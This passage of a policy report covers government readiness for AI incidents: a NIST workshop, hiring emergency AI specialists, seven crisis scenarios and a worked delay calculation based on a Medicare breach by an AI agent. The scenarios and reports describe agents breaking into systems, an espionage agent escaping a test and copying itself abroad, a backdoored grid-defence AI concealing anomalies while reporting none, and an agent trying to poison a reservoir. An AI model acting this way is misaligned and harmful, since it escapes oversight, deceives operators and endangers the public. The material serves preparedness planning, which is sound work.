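An exercise helps an agency only if the agency fixes the problems it reveals. CNAS recommends regular exercises with companies and non-profits, and a permanent way to review real incidents. A bill Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a permanent review board. ExecutiveGov reports that its five members would investigate major cyber and AI incidents but would not act as regulators.

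### NIST's workshop and its plans

On May 14, 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how organisations should respond to AI incidents. NIST's programme lists a panel on who is responsible for what when AI agents are involved. One panellist, Ian Reynolds, worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two months later.

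Participants concluded that ordinary incident response works poorly for AI agents. Security staff usually contain an intrusion by isolating the affected machine, but an agent may have logins for other services and keep acting through them. Responders therefore also need to cancel the agent's permissions. Standard monitoring of networks and devices may also miss a change in how a model behaves or a planted instruction that redirects it. Participants wanted more detailed records of what agents read, decide and do, but recognised that these records may contain sensitive information that needs protection.

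Suppliers hold much of the evidence. If a hospital buys an agent through a reseller, the model's developer may hold the records of the agent's reasoning and a cloud company may hold the network logs, and the hospital may have no right to either. Participants called for contracts that require suppliers to give notice of incidents, keep evidence and allow audits. Governments buy a lot of AI themselves, so they can demand these terms without waiting for a new law. An agency could, for example, refuse to sign a contract that lacks a named emergency contact. These contracts would not give the agency access to models that a developer uses only internally.

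NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, Special Publication 800-61, and the half of the update on misuse and malfunction is more relevant to most of the emergencies considered here. In NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, this work emphasizes harm to national security and public safety. This half is also less certain, since MeriTalk describes it as only "possible". NIST also intends to revise its advice on keeping logs, set up a community of practitioners, and use exercises to find further gaps.

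The roadmap has no deadlines. According to NIST's *Incident Response*, the current guide took a year to go from draft (April 3, 2024) to final version (April 3, 2025). At the same pace, a draft released in early 2027 would become final in early 2028. If the length of hacking tasks that models can do keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow almost sixfold during that year. NIST could limit the problem by separating advice that goes out of date slowly, such as who should call whom, from lists of warning signs that it can update every few months.

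### Finding specialists in time

An agency can have a good plan but nobody who can carry out the technical parts. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O’Brien, Williams and colleagues, examined whether the US government could bring in outside specialists fast enough. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy released the study with two partners in November 2025. It found that most of the relevant experts work outside government and that the government would need them within days or weeks. Even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months.

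Security clearances also make it harder for the government to bring in AI experts quickly. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level can take six months to more than a year. Foreign citizens, who make up a significant share of AI experts in the United States, cannot get a clearance.

The study illustrates the need with seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years:

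| Crisis | Work for AI specialists |
|---|---|
| A public model works out secrets about spy satellites from unclassified sources | Establish what it revealed and whether other models could do the same |
| A military warning system skips a required human check | Find out why and examine similar systems |
| A foreign state activates a backdoor in an AI system used in critical infrastructure | Find the backdoor while essential services keep running |
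| An American espionage agent escapes during a test and copies itself across borders | Learn to recognise the copies and help cut off their computing power |
| Hackers steal and spread the weights of a model that can design biological agents | Assess the danger and help protect other developers |
| Someone bypasses a model's safeguards and creates a new pathogen | Trace the models involved and strengthen their safeguards |
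| A drug company's agent designs a poison and tries to get it into a reservoir | Shut down the agent and look for others like it |

In a longer version of the backdoor scenario, the AI system defends the power grid. Operators notice small, unexplained changes in the flow of power, while the system reports no problems. It has also stopped flagging a kind of intrusion attempt it used to catch. The system might be helping the attackers, but the operators can't switch it off without disrupting the grid. A general cybersecurity team searches for malware and finds none, so somebody has to examine the model itself.

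The study selected scenarios in which AI specialists would make a substantial difference, so its list cannot show how often an AI emergency would require them. Services Australia's own analysts confirmed the Medicare flaw within days because it was an ordinary software weakness. Specialists matter most when responders need to know why a model acted as it did or what it might do next.

Each of the three most promising hiring routes has a serious limitation. One lets the government split a specialist's salary with the organisation lending them, but it excludes for-profit companies, which employ much of the talent. Another is open to consultants from companies, but they can't do work that regular employees already do. The third doesn't have that restriction, but it doesn't let the government split the salary, so a specialist might have to take a large pay cut. Specialists may also own shares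 in their employers, which can create conflicts of interest under federal rules.

The study proposes six remedies:

1. List the AI security experts whom each agency already employs.
2. Create a national reserve of specialists with clearances, who train together and can start work quickly.
3. Sign contracts in advance with organisations that can supply people, including experts on retainer.
4. Create a hiring route for private-sector specialists in a crisis, or widen an existing one.
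5. Speed up clearances and apply more consistent rules on past drug use.
6. Employ recruiters who can judge technical skill.

The first option would cost little, and agencies could start it immediately. The study describes the reserve as the most complete solution and suggests giving its members pay and job protection like those of military reservists. It argues that permanently employing hundreds of specialists at salaries competitive with the private sector would cost too much, and that their knowledge would soon go out of date.

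Even with better hiring rules, a reserve would struggle to recruit the people who best understand a dangerous system, because they work for its developer. The developer will need them during the crisis and may itself be under investigation. Specialists from a rival company would be more independent, but they could learn the developer's trade secrets. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer's staff to operate the system while reservists from universities and non-profits check what they say. The government would also need a few permanent experts who can tell when to call the reserve.

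### A worked readiness check

The sum-of-delays test from the first section can show which preparations would help most. In the Medicare case, 89 days passed between the agent's first access and the report to Australia's cyber centre. OpenAI took 54 days to notice and another 30 to tell Australia. The message then sat in the inbox for 1½ days, and checking took 3½.

The windows below are illustrative assumptions: 7 days for a fast-moving agent, 30 days for runaway AI research, and 120 days for a dangerous ability to appear in open-weight models. The check also assumes that the government needs two days to act after the cyber centre hears and that each improvement leaves the other delays unchanged.

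| Improvement | Total delay, including two days to act | 7-day window | 30-day window | 120-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 days | 84 days late | 61 days late | 29 days to spare |
| Staff open reports at once | 89½ days | 82½ days late | 59½ days late | 30½ days to spare |
| The agency forwards reports before checking them | 87½ days | 80½ days late | 57½ days late | 32½ days to spare |
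| The developer gives notice within 2 days | 63 days | 56 days late | 33 days late | 57 days to spare |
| The developer notices within 1 day | 38 days | 31 days late | 8 days late | 82 days to spare |
| Both developer improvements | 10 days | 3 days late | 20 days to spare | 110 days to spare |
| All four improvements | 5 days | 2 days to spare | 25 days to spare | 115 days to spare |

Faster noticing saves 53 days, more than any other single improvement. It depends on the developer's monitoring, which a government can demand or inspect but usually can't run itself. But faster noticing alone isn't enough to meet a 30-day window. The government also needs prompt notice, which OpenAI later gave in New South Wales.

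The government's own delay of five days is much shorter than the developer's 84, but it determines whether the government can respond in time to a seven-day emergency. Once the developer notices and reports quickly, those five days make up half of the remaining delay. The prime minister's office heard four days after the cyber centre did. If the response needed that office's approval, the total in the last row would rise to nine days, and the government would again be too late. Sending the first report to both offices at the same time would avoid the extra four days.

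If the government needs outside specialists before it can act, and hiring them takes 90 days, the total in the last row rises to 95 days, 65 more than a 30-day window allows. A reserve of specialists who could start within three days would cut the total to eight days. That would save 87 days, more than noticing the problem sooner saves in the Medicare case, but the government would still miss the seven-day window by a day.

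One breach of a statistics website can't establish typical delays, so a government should replace these figures with its own. It can send unannounced test messages to measure how long staff take to open and forward a report, and call out reservists to measure how soon they start work. To learn about delays at developers, officials can ask each company when its recent incidents began, when it noticed them and when it told those affected.
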